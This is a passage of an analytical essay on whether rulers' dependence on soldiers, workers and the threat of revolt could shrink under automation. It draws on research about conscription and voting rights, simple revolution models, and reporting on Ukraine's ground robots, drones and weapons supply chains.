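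| | Yearly chance of extending the vote to more men |
|---|---|
| No conscription, peace or war | about 1.5% |
| Conscription, peace | 2.3% |
| Conscription, war | 11.9% |

If these yearly chances compound, a country with conscripts has about a 40 per cent chance of widening the male franchise during a four-year war, against 6 per cent for a country without them. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because there were only 47 extensions in all, and fewer in wartime. But the result held up in several checks, including one that controlled for fixed differences between countries, and conscription had no similar effect on votes for women, whom hardly any state conscripted.

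If soldiers' leverage came from governments' fear of armed men coming home, reforms should have clustered just after wars and gone beyond the right to vote. Ingesson and colleagues found no effect of conscription on transitions to democracy, either in general or just after a war. They conclude that governments extended the vote in return for military service, to make it look fair to send men to their deaths. Canada did this openly in 1917, when conscription was unpopular. Parliament gave the vote to everyone serving in the forces, including nurses and soldiers under 21. A second law that year took the vote away from many citizens born in enemy countries.

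Countries with conscript armies were no less prone to coups than those without, and Chile's generals used conscripts to overthrow an elected government in 1973. So the need for soldiers may have helped some men get the vote without doing much to protect democracy afterwards.

### Why pay with votes?

Ticchi and Vindigni built a mathematical model to explain why a government that needs soldiers might offer them votes instead of money. In their model, a rich elite governs and poorer citizens do the fighting. If the citizens don't fight hard, the country loses and everyone permanently forfeits part of their income to the enemy. Fighting hard is unpleasant and dangerous, so the citizens do it only if they expect something in return.

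The elite would rather promise them money than power. But wars end, and after a long peace the rich will be tempted to cut the payments. Soldiers can foresee this. The vote is a more believable promise because citizens who have it can set the taxes themselves. What the elite does then depends on how much it would lose in a defeat:

- If it would lose little, it offers nothing and accepts the risk of defeat.
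- If it would lose a moderate amount, it may give up power, because nobody would believe a promise of money alone.
- If it would lose a great deal, it can keep power and promise money, because everyone knows that it dare not break its word to people it may need again.

Prussia is their main example of the third case. After Napoleon crushed its army in 1806, the government abolished serfdom and created elected municipal bodies with a fairly wide franchise, then introduced general military service. Prussia, and later Germany, built a welfare state long before it became democratic. Bismarck gave all men over 25 a vote for the German parliament in 1871, but that parliament could not choose the government.

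An elite with a machine army would not need the citizens' effort, however great the foreign threat. In this model, it would therefore have no reason to offer them votes or money. It might have other reasons to share power, but the model does not include them.

The historical evidence for the model is mixed. Over the First World War, Britain mobilised 13 per cent of its population, and France and Germany about a fifth each. Several countries introduced universal suffrage during the war or shortly afterwards. But of the nine western European countries for which Ticchi and Vindigni date universal suffrage without qualifications, four (Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden) were neutral in that war. In Germany and Austria, defeat and revolution removed the emperors who had needed the soldiers. Their successors held the elections, so this was not a case of rulers keeping a bargain with their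 soldiers.

Women's votes fit the theory loosely at best. Ingesson and colleagues attribute Britain's partial extension of the vote to women in 1918 mainly to their war work. But the law set women's minimum voting age at 30, which excluded most of the young women who had worked in the shell factories. French women also worked in munitions, yet France did not give them the vote until the Second World War. Hundreds of thousands of Black Americans served in the two world wars, but southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. Service seems to have helped people mainly when they could also threaten to withhold it, or when a political party expected to gain from their votes.

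*Democracy and International Conflict* (2016) argues that elites had a more calculating motive for sharing power. Poorer citizens pay less of the tax for each new battleship, so they are more willing to support military spending, and a government that wanted to look formidable abroad could gain by letting them decide how much to spend. Case studies of Britain, France and the United States support this, though such studies can rarely rule out other motives.

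### Votes without armies

Other people won the vote with no mass army involved. Britain widened its franchise in 1867 and 1884 without conscription. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after a long petition campaign, without a war or the threat of one. Belgium's parliament accepted votes for all men that same year, during a general strike, but gave extra votes to educated and property-owning men.

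Finland is a stronger case for the power of workers. A general strike spread through the Russian Empire in 1905, and the tsar conceded a Finnish parliament elected by all adults, including women. He had already disbanded Finland's own army. By Ticchi and Vindigni's figures, 45 per cent of Finland's whole population had the vote in 1910, compared with 22 per cent in Germany, which had conscription, and 18 per cent in Britain.

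These cases weaken Weber's claim that democracy was a purely military matter. They offer only limited reassurance about automation, because people in Belgium and Finland still won the vote by refusing to do work that the state and employers needed. Of these cases, only New Zealand suggests that people can win political rights without much ability to disrupt anything, and even there the campaigners were appealing to a parliament that men had elected.

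### What happened when the armies shrank?

Great powers have needed far fewer soldiers since about 1970. Onorato and colleagues estimate that wartime mobilisation fell by about two percentage points after that year, returning it to roughly its level before railways. They attribute the fall to precision weapons that can strike from a distance. Their evidence for this cause is weaker than for railways, because great powers have fought few large wars since then and the link with cruise missiles disappears when both world wars are excluded from the data. But nobody disputes that the armies shrank. If people kept political power only because rulers needed them as soldiers, they should have lost some of it by now.

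In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that the steep taxes on the rich of the twentieth century were compensation for conscription. In their account, if the state conscripted poor men, fairness required it to tax rich men heavily. They found that universal suffrage alone had not produced such taxes. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918, and was still 91 per cent for most of the 1950s. It has been below 40 per cent since 1987. Changes in economic thinking and competition for mobile capital must explain part of that fall, but the timing fits the theory.

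People in the United States and Britain kept the vote after conscription ended. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, and supporters argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The draft ended two years later, but 18-year-olds can still vote more than fifty years on. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and has not narrowed its franchise since.

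This is probably the best evidence that rights can outlive the need that helped to create them. The vote is harder to take back than a tax, because people who have it can use it to keep it. But this was a mild test, since governments that no longer needed mass armies still needed workers and taxpayers, as well as human soldiers and police to enforce their orders. No democracy has yet been able to govern without any of these people.

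### The threat of revolution

People whose labour nobody wants could still threaten to overthrow the government. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a well-known theory of democracy on this threat. In its simplest form, an elite holds all formal power and citizens' only power is to revolt. Acemoglu (2026) teaches this version as the revolution constraint in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*.

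Take a country's total income as 1. The rich receive a share θ of it, so the citizens receive 1 − θ. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys a share μ of all income, and the citizens divide what is left, 1 − μ. They gain by revolting when

1 − μ > 1 − θ, which is the same as θ > μ.

Citizens gain from a revolt when the rich hold a larger share of income than the revolt would destroy. If the rich hold 60 per cent and a revolt would destroy 30 per cent, the citizens' income would rise from 40 to 70 per cent of the pre-revolt total.

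The elite can prevent this by handing over some income. But Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) point out in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that revolt is easiest at particular moments, such as recessions, when people have less to lose. Once the moment passes, the rich can take the money back. The citizens know this, so the elite may have to give them the vote as a more lasting guarantee. Soldiers face the same problem of broken promises in Ticchi and Vindigni's model. The elite's remaining option is repression. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* that elites may be forced to democratise when repression costs too much and nobody believes their promises. Machines that would fire on any crowd could make repression much cheaper.

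There is decent evidence that fear of revolution contributed to voting reform in Europe. Aidt and Jensen, in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure the threat of revolution between 1820 and 1938, and found strong support for its effect on reform. Revolutions next door are a better measure than riots at home because they frighten a government but aren't caused by its own reforms. Fear of revolution might also explain why neutral countries reformed during and after the First World War, when several of their neighbours' governments were collapsing. This is consistent with the finding about conscripts, since the people rulers feared need not have been soldiers.

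### More to gain and less chance of winning

Acemoglu's simplest version has no place for better-armed rulers, because every revolt succeeds. As an illustration, suppose instead that a revolt succeeds with probability p and that failed rebels get nothing. The citizens can then expect p(1 − μ) from revolting, and revolt pays when

p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ.

Full automation would affect both sides of this inequality. Machines that replace workers would send more income to their owners and raise θ, so that the citizens had less to lose. Machines that replace soldiers would lower p. With μ fixed at 0.3, the results could look like this:

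| Share of the rich (θ) | Chance of success (p) | Expected from revolt | Income without revolt | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.40 | Yes, just |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Yes |

In the first row, the citizens need at least a 57 per cent chance of success for revolt to be worth it. In the other two, they have so little that about 7 per cent is enough. To deter revolt, automated force would therefore have to reduce their chances by more than automated production had reduced their stake in the existing order. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, and the answer could depend on a difference as small as the one between the last two rows.

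These invented numbers probably make revolt look more attractive than it would be. Failed rebels may lose their lives as well as their income, and even very poor people can care a great deal about staying alive. The model also treats millions of citizens as deciding together. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1971 that each person who joins a revolt takes on the full risk but adds almost nothing to its chances, and would enjoy the new regime even if he stayed at home. Machines that could watch everyone would make it even harder for people to organise.

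Rulers could also prevent a revolt cheaply. In the last row, transferring 2 per cent of national income to the citizens would remove their gain from revolting. The citizens would then live on 7 per cent of national income, and only while they remained a threat. If their chance of success later fell from 10 per cent to 5, they would not gain from revolting even if the rulers stopped the transfer.

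The order of automation would also matter. If factories ran themselves while soldiers were still human, θ might reach 0.95 with p still at 0.6, and citizens could expect a revolt to bring them more than eight times their income. Owners would have strong reasons to share their wealth or to arm themselves quickly. If the armed machines came first, p could fall to 0.05 while the citizens still earned 0.4. The citizens would have no reason to revolt until they lost their jobs, and by then they would have little chance of winning.

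## How much of an army's work can machines do today?

Whether armed machines will arrive before self-running factories depends partly on how much armies have already automated. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which is short of soldiers and sends machines in their place where it can. Besides aerial drones, it uses unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), which carry supplies, wounded soldiers or weapons.

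Nearly all of these machines have a human operator. Ihor Shmyryov runs the UGV department at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence innovation platform. He told UNITED24 Media that operators steer the vehicles, monitor them and make the key decisions. The outlet describes most UGVs as "avatars" rather than independent robots.

### What the mission counts measure

Ukrainian officials have given these totals for UGV missions in 2026:

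| Month | Missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| March | more than 9,000 |
| April | more than 10,000 |
| August | 25,143 |
| October | 31,398 |

The vast majority of Ukraine's ground drone missions are simple supply runs, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Sources disagree about which forces the totals cover. In Infobae's *Los drones terrestres ucranianos cumplieron en octubre 31.398 misiones en la guerra* (2026), the Defence Ministry credits October's missions to the Defence Forces, which include both the armed forces and the National Guard. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) attributes the rise from January to August to the National Guard alone. But its January figure is identical to the ministry's, so UA.News has probably mislabelled the same count.

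The totals also come from a scheme in which units earn points for each successful mission they log and spend them on more equipment. This gives units a reason to report runs they would once have left unrecorded, and perhaps to exaggerate, so the real increase may be smaller than fourfold, though it is still large. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s 25th Airborne Brigade moves ground robots from testing to combat* (2026) reports that 167 units were using ground robots in March, up from 67 the previous November. Reuters journalists visited a robot unit in September, and their report in The Straits Times, *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, describes ground drones as a frequent sight on the routes into besieged cities.

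### Finding and striking targets

Machines have taken over more of the killing and wounding than of any other military work. Matlack and Gill (2026) estimate that drones cause up to 80 per cent of Russian casualties. UA.News' *Unmanned Systems Forces Struck More Than 20,000 Occupiers in November* (2026) reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate drone branch, claims to have killed or wounded 20,025 Russian soldiers that month, about 29 per cent of the 68,104 losses that Ukraine claims in total. The figures are compatible because ordinary brigades also have drone teams, but outsiders can rarely check one side's claims about the other's losses.

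A basic drone team consists of a pilot, a spotter and a technician, according to Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots*. The pilot is hard to replace. Matlack and Gill cite an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80 per cent of a mission's success.

Software is now taking over the duller parts of the pilot's job. A heavy bomber drone can spend more than 25 minutes flying to its target and as long flying back. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes how a Ukrainian unit called Lasar's Group lets route-planning software fly up to five bombers while one pilot connects to each for a few minutes to line up the strike. A raid by fifty bombers would need ten pilots instead of fifty. Small reconnaissance drones can fly out, hover and return while the operator only turns the camera. The head of Sine Engineering, a drone technology company,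 estimates that 70 to 80 per cent of the current need for autonomy is in reconnaissance. So units mostly want autonomy to save pilots' time, and a person still picks the target.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes software that finishes the last stretch of an attack, for instance after a drone loses its link to the pilot, from systems that conduct a whole engagement by themselves. In the first case a pilot has normally chosen the target and could have refused to, whereas a system that conducts the whole engagement can kill without anyone ever seeing the victim. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, writes that both Russia and Ukraine have fielded fully autonomous drones and that these have killed soldiers. He gives no numbers, so it is hard to tell how often software has chosen a person to kill, and he adds that full autonomy has only just begun to affect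 strategy.

### Holding ground

In late 2025, Ukraine's Third Army Corps put an uncrewed ground vehicle with a machine gun in a front-line position and, by its own account, kept it there for 45 days with no soldiers present. Kirichenko (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* that soldiers controlled it remotely and that it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all. Many outlets have repeated the story, but the corps is the only source for it.

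Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026) explains how an armed turret works. The operator sets a sector, and the turret scans it for movement and body heat. When the turret detects something, it starts tracking it and alerts the operator, who decides whether to fire. Because the turret scans on its own, one operator in a shelter can cover three or four sectors.

Grenade launchers come closer to autonomy. A soldier marks the edges of a wood, and if infantry are moving inside, the turret fires across the area in a zigzag without further aiming. The soldier chooses the area but not which people are fired at, so whether this counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether the "target" is the area or the people in it. The Third Army Corps has also shown an air-defence robot that can find, track and hit aircraft and drones by itself.

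Holding ground involves more than shooting at people who try to cross it. Kirichenko writes that when small groups of Russians slip past Ukrainian positions into a town, soldiers have to clear and hold it. A stationary UGV also has to be dug in, or Russian drones will soon destroy it, and if a round jams, the robot can't fire until someone comes to clear the jam.

Armed unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) are still fairly rare. Dnes.bg, a Bulgarian news site retelling a Forbes article, reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the armed forces to field at least 50,000 UGVs of all kinds in 2026. It also cites an estimate that replacing most front-line positions would take 150,000 to 200,000 UGVs a year. So even if Ukraine meets the target, it will have a quarter to a third of the UGVs needed to replace those positions, and most of them will carry supplies.

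### Assault

In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia brigade attacked Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi without sending any soldiers onto the battlefield. According to Severini, dozens of ground and aerial machines overran the positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter. Soldiers piloted all of them remotely. Robots took another Russian position in spring 2026. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) calls this a milestone but cautions against reading too much into it. It predicts that ground robots will support infantry more than replace them for the foreseeable future.

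Most assaults mix robots and people. NC13, the Third Army Corps' attack-robot company, described one of its operations to Ukrainska Pravda. One robot exploded at the enemy position before the attack started, and another crossed the field beside the infantry and detonated on command. A third covered the soldiers with a grenade launcher. Artillery still killed one of the soldiers, and a fourth robot brought back his body. In April 2026, the Defence Ministry announced "drone assault units" that, as Milwaukee Independent reports, combine aerial drones, ground robots and infantry.

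Russian soldiers have also surrendered to robots, although accounts differ on when this first happened. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers* dates the first capture without infantry to July 2025. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a surrender in January 2026 as probably the first to a ground robot. Militaries have an interest in claiming firsts, and these reports are better evidence that robots can take prisoners than that they often do.

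NC13's deputy commander told Reuters that UGVs struggle with obstacles, and there are too few of them to attack in swarms as aerial drones do. They also cannot clear a building or trench the way an infantry team can.

### Supply and evacuation

A colonel in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade says that ground drones handle 70 per cent of its front-line logistics. Kirichenko cites a BBC report that ground drones delivered up to 90 per cent of supplies to positions around Pokrovsk in November 2025. These figures cover the last and most dangerous stretch of the supply route, where attack drones destroy pickup trucks. Farther from the front, people still drive the lorries and run the depots.

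The robots carry small loads. In its first year, the Third Army Corps made about 20,000 runs and moved nearly 4,000 tonnes, according to Censor.NET's summary of a column by its commander, Andrii Biletskyi. Kohanets's *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers* gives the corps' figures as more than 18,000 missions and 4,500 tons. These figures imply an average load of 200 to 250 kilograms. If every mission in October carried that much, Ukraine's robots delivered 200 to 250 tonnes a day, roughly the weight of 5,000 artillery shells, along a front of about 1,200 kilometres. That can sustain scattered infantry positions, but it is a small part of what an army of hundreds of thousands consumes.

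A typical run is slow and tiring for the operator. Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* describes one at about eight kilometres an hour through darkness, snow and ice, with the operator watching closely to avoid losing the vehicle. The official totals leave out failures. One Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five.

Soldiers from the National Guard's Lava regiment have reported a combat drive of nearly 20 kilometres without operator intervention, which they call the first of its kind in the world. They had scanned the route with a laser beforehand to build a 3D model. The vehicle used cameras and sensors to navigate and detect obstacles, and could have continued if its satellite link had failed. The operators could concentrate on mines and ambush drones. This is an advance over steering by hand, but it depends on someone having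 scanned the road and on shelling not having changed it since.

Robots are useful for evacuation because rescuing one wounded soldier can endanger a medic and two soldiers with a stretcher. The Third Army Corps says that it evacuated more than 600 wounded soldiers by robot in its first year, and that in some sectors only robots evacuate the wounded. Yet according to the Lava soldiers, robots carry out at most 0.3 per cent of all medical evacuations.

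Both claims could be true. Biletskyi says that his corps operates half of the army's UGVs, so if it also did half of the robot evacuations, the army's total would be around 1,200 a year. That would be 0.3 per cent of about 400,000 medical evacuations. This seems too many if the count covers only wounded men leaving the front line, but not if it also includes sick soldiers and every transfer between aid stations and hospitals. In that case, robots would make much more than 0.3 per cent of the most dangerous journeys.

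### Repair

Robots need a lot of repair, and people still do it by hand. Driving and firing shake bolts loose and damage electronics, so crews inspect every combat robot after every mission. Ukrainian troops modify most of the unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) they receive. Robots from only five of 13 manufacturers passed a live-fire test held by the 3rd Assault Brigade and a Ukrainian research group. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* lists shortages of spare parts and problems making dozens of different models work together.

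Drones also need changes to their software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks to stay effective against an adapting enemy, according to the analysts Justin Bronk and Jack Watling, quoted in RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*. Soldiers in the 25th Airborne Brigade report faults directly to the manufacturers. A ruler with a drone army would therefore need engineers as well as mechanics for as long as the war lasted.

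### Command

In command, machines mostly sort information and suggest actions. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, software from the American company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, radars and social media and picks out vehicles and other objects, and officers can ask it questions in plain English. Other systems propose targets. According to Severini, the United States used Maven, a planning and targeting program from Palantir with AI from Anthropic, in its recent war with Iran.

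People still give the orders, but Wood and colleagues note concerns about automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a computer recommends. An officer who approves every target on a list could in principle refuse, but in practice does little to restrain anyone.

Robots have also made some commanders' work harder by giving them more to plan, though Biletskyi expects automation to free people for planning. A Khartiia officer told Ukrainska Pravda that headquarters sometimes send armed UGVs on missions without considering what the vehicles can do, and that commanders need UGV specialists to advise them.

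### The people behind the machines

Armies call the ratio of combat troops to support personnel the tooth-to-tail ratio. The US Army historian John McGrath estimated in 2007 that combat troops made up about half of the American force in France in 1918, and roughly 30 to 40 per cent of American forces in later major wars. At 35 per cent, there are almost two support personnel for every combat soldier.

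Drones make the ratio of fighting troops to support troops harder to calculate, because a pilot in a shelter four kilometres behind the line does a rifleman's job from what used to be the rear. Severini expects that machines may increasingly do the fighting while people move into maintenance, refinement and training. RUSI's article says that an older type of large military drone can need 150 to 200 people to sustain its operations, including pilots, targeting crews and maintenance crews. Small drones need far fewer, but Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, described 15 interlocking functions behind each pilot's kill, among them surveillance, electronic warfare and making explosives, in remarks that the Ukrainian site Hvylya reports from The Economist.

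The Lowy Institute reports that one Termit UGV made 18 sorties in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours a sortie. If that was typical, October's UGV missions took about 154,000 hours of driving, which is full-time work for roughly 900 people at forty hours a week. That is a small number for an army of that size, but it covers only the driving. According to another Lowy Institute article, each mission also typically needs a team of soldiers to supervise and support it.

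The operators are much safer than the soldiers they replace, but there may not be fewer of them. Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion told the Kyiv Independent in July 2025, "So far, we haven’t reduced personnel, we’ve reduced risk." RAND made much the same point in April 2026. Lasar's Group is an exception, but only for the pilots.

Biletskyi has set the most ambitious public target, to replace about a third of his corps' front-line troops with ground robots by the end of 2026. His longer-term forecasts vary. The Lowy Institute reports that he thinks robots could eventually cut front-line infantry by up to 80 per cent, but Novyny.LIVE quotes him as saying that they could replace up to half of the infantry and never all of it.

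Even if he succeeds, the corps might not shrink much. Suppose 350 people in a force of 1,000 fight at the front. Replacing a third of them with robots would remove about 117 people from danger, or 12 per cent of the force. If the robots needed 60 extra operators and mechanics, the force would shrink by only 57 people, or 6 per cent. If they needed 120, it would grow slightly. These staffing figures are invented, but they show how a ruler could replace many infantry and still need almost as many people.

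Greater safety could still reduce desertion, because fear of death is one reason soldiers desert, and an operator in a shelter is less afraid of dying. Severini worries that the public will more easily tolerate wars with few casualties. A ruler could benefit from both effects long before he could do without the operators.

### Russia, China and the United States

Russia uses ground robots for the same jobs as Ukraine does, and it sharply increased its use of them in the winter of 2025. Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, lists the Courier, Depesha and Impuls models as well as vehicles that front-line units have improvised, but he thinks Ukraine is ahead in deploying ground robots. The Lowy Institute also mentions Russian work on an armed platform and on a swarm concept called Roy, though a concept is weak evidence of what will work in battle.

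Russia is adding people to its drone force as well. In April 2026, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said the force had 101,000 personnel and would grow to 165,000. These figures are an estimate by Russia's enemy, although Robotics Press' *Russia's 165,000-Person Drone Force Signals Shift to Permanent Unmanned Warfare Branch* treats them as confirmed. If they are roughly right, Russia plans a drone force about as large as Britain's entire regular armed forces.

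China showed armed four-legged robots, unmanned vehicles and large drones at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. But it has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no record of how well its machines work in mud or under jamming and enemy fire. China may be ahead of Ukraine in some of this technology, but there is no way to tell from a parade.

The American military relies on AI most visibly in command, but an American company is also trying to build humanoid soldiers. Foundation Future Industries sent two of its Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine in early 2026 to carry cargo in dangerous areas. Zambian Observer's *Ukraine begins testing humanoid combat robots from the US*, which retells a CNBC report, says that the robot can lift only 20 kilograms and is not waterproof. An unmanned ground vehicle carries ten times as much on an average run. Digi24's *Ucraina testează un robot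 care să fie trimis pe front* adds that humanoids are expensive, often lose their balance, and have roughly 20 motors that must all work perfectly.

The company's chief executive promises "superhuman abilities" in the next model, and Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026) reports that the robots could carry weapons from 2027. The company has research contracts worth $24 million with the US Army, Navy and Air Force. It says that a human will authorise the robots' use of force, but its chief executive says that the robots will have to decide for themselves in some urgent situations. Urgent situations are common in combat, so the robots could end up deciding for themselves most of the time.

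### Why armies still need people

Most ground robots need a constant link to an operator. Jamming and the limited reach of fibre-optic cable restrict them, as they do aerial drones, and RAND adds that hills or bad weather can also interrupt the signal. Ukrainian crews now use Starlink satellites for the link, with radios and airborne relays as backups. A robot that drives itself needs a lot of computing power. Onboard computers make it more expensive and complex, but if the computing is done elsewhere, the robot still needs a link.

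Terrain is the other physical obstacle. Wheels and tracks are cheap and easy to repair, but infantry can climb, jump and wade where most robots can't. Armies can adapt some terrain for robots, but someone has to do the digging. Tonya Levchuk of the Liberty Ukraine Foundation says that trenches will have to be wider and smoother, with better cover from above, so that UGVs can move through them safely.

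In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that people who imagine robots replacing soldiers think only about substitution and forget complements, the other work that a new machine makes necessary. Cars replaced horses, but only after people had built roads, garages and petrol stations. Computers also created work for programmers, technicians and regulators.

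Lindsay also argues that AI succeeds in business because companies have plenty of data, can try the same task many times and operate under the rule of law. Wars, by contrast, are rare and confusing, and the enemy tries to mislead the machine.

His main example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for an automatic defence against nuclear missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project because he thought nobody could write software for it that would work the first time. Programmers would have to make assumptions about the enemy's missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. Parnas pointed out that military software normally becomes reliable because people repair it in the field, as when helicopters carried programmers out to Navy ships. A missile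 war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

The war in Ukraine has weakened part of Lindsay's case. After more than four years of fighting, and with 31,000 ground missions a month, engineers have plenty of data and many chances to try again. Lindsay's joke that war at machine speed is always ten years away sounds less convincing now that autonomous drones have reportedly killed soldiers. His point about complements has held up better. Ukraine's machines improve because soldiers report faults and engineers fix them every few weeks, and a drone that has learned this year's Russian tactics may fail against next year's. But this doesn't show that people will always have to do this work. If software could diagnose its own failures and rewrite itself at the front, one of the main complements would disappear too.

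People can be deceived too. Ukrainian troops intercepted a Russian report of an attack by large armoured vehicles, when the Russians were facing one camouflaged robot with a heavy machine gun. A fair test compares a machine's mistakes with those of frightened soldiers. But a soldier who doubts what he sees can ask someone, wait or go and look, whereas a weapon that chooses its own targets will act on a mistake unless its designers anticipated it.

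### Policing a city

Protecting a ruler from his own people is in some ways an easier job for machines than fighting a war. City streets are paved, the government can control the phone network, and a vehicle can scan the same route every night. Nobody will be attacking the link to the operator unless rebels bring their own drones and jammers. Driving 20 kilometres along a scanned road is a much smaller achievement in a capital than at the front, and driverless taxis were already on London's streets in spring 2026, ahead of their public launch. Lindsay expects militaries to use AI more in settings with orderly institutions, and a city at peace has more of those than a battlefield.

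Other parts of the job are harder. Police have to search flats, tell a thief from a shopkeeper and arrest people without killing them. A robot that cannot clear a building cannot search one properly. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, suggests that humanoids could have an advantage on stairs and ladders and in narrow corridors, which are built for people. Walking along a border fence is much simpler than questioning a family at home. Foundation says that it is in "very close contact" with the US Department of Homeland Security about using Phantom to patrol the southern border.

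Shooting at a crowd is simpler than either. In Iran in January 2026, security forces used snipers and heavy machine guns against crowds, and Ukraine already mounts heavy machine guns on UGVs. A few dozen operators in a guarded building could fire such guns down a main street, and a ruler could choose them far more carefully than a whole army. But he would still need thousands of police afterwards to identify, arrest and guard the people who had been there.

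## Could robots build the robots, from the mine to the finished weapon?

A ruler who found machines for that police work as well would still depend on the people who make them. Human workers could build Amodei's ten million drones without much trouble. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16 million drones in 2025, including civilian ones. A ruler therefore needs robots to build his robots only if he also wants to stop depending on workers. He would then have to automate every step back to the mine, or buy from someone who had.

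### The supply chain of one attack drone

A small attack drone of the kind both sides fly in Ukraine has a frame, four motors, a battery, a camera, a few circuit boards, a radio or a spool of optical fibre, and an explosive charge. These are the main stages behind it:

| Stage | Human labour left | Who dominates it |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | A lot: people solder, fit and test by hand | China for civilian drones, Ukraine and Russia for attack drones |
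| Motors and magnets | Moderate: machines wind and press, people load, finish and check | China, with over nine-tenths of the strongest magnets |
| Batteries | Moderate: machines make the cells, people run and repair the lines | China, with about three-quarters of production |
| Cameras and sensors | Little on the production line | Japan's Sony for image sensors |
| Chips | Little handling, but many engineers and technicians | Taiwan's TSMC for the most advanced chips |
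| Machine tools | A lot: skilled fitters assemble and align them | Japan, Germany and China |
| Refining | Small control rooms, larger repair crews | China for rare earths, lithium and cobalt |
| Mining | Varies from driverless lorries to hand digging | China for rare earths, Australia for lithium, Congo for cobalt |
| Electricity | Small crews at power stations, many more on the grid | Usually the state or local companies |

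Assembly needs the most workers, but it is also the easiest stage to move or restaff. Ukrainian volunteers have assembled drones at kitchen tables, and Denain and Rivière note that production started in workshops without factory lines and later passed two million a year.

Magnets take fewer workers to make and are much harder to replace. In April 2025, China began to require licences for exports of several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Ford stopped a car plant in Chicago for a week that May because it ran short of magnets, which make up a tiny part of a car's cost. Batteries had already caused similar trouble for Skydio, an American drone maker. After China imposed sanctions on it in October 2024, the company had to ration its customers to one battery per drone.

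A piloted drone can fly on cheap, older chips that several countries make. A drone that picks its own targets needs a better processor, and companies train its software on the most advanced chips. TSMC makes about nine-tenths of those, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A ruler who dismisses his pilots may therefore depend more on foreign chipmakers than one who keeps them.

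The explosive charge has its own supply chain, and parts of it already need few people. The German arms company Rheinmetall opened a shell factory in Lower Saxony in August 2025. It expects to make 350,000 artillery shells a year there by 2027 with about 500 employees, or about 700 shells per employee.

China comes closest to controlling the whole chain, though it still lacks ASML's best chipmaking machines. Most other rulers control little beyond assembly. A king with oil money can buy finished drones, so he needs no arms workers of his own but depends on the exporting government. Premise 2, that rulers need workers to equip their forces, is therefore already only partly true of him.

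### What "lights-out" factories do without people

A lights-out factory can run with the lights off because it needs nobody on the production floor. The best-known example belongs to FANUC, a Japanese company whose robots have built other robots near Mount Fuji since 2001. According to a much-repeated account from 2003, they made about 50 robots a day and could run unattended for up to 30 days. The Chinese company Xiaomi says its Beijing plant runs around the clock without production workers and can make ten million phones a year.

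Both companies still employ many people, including about 10,000 at FANUC. Technicians repair the machines, engineers program them and set them up for new models, and inspectors investigate faults. The phone factory also assembles parts from many suppliers, whose own plants may employ many workers.

Lights-out production suits goods that stay the same for a long time. Ukraine's engineers change their drones every few weeks, and a factory making them would have to adapt its line almost as often. Tesla tried to automate much of its Model 3 assembly in 2017 and missed its production targets by a wide margin. Elon Musk admitted in 2018 that excessive automation had been a mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". The forecasts below depend heavily on better AI because it could make production lines much easier to change.

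### How many robots does the world make?

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots came out of factories in 2026. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists two research firms' worldwide estimates of 19,100 and more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from China alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put China's total at more than 40,000. Trackers disagree even about single companies. AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped about 8,400 robots in those six months by one count and 9,700 by another.

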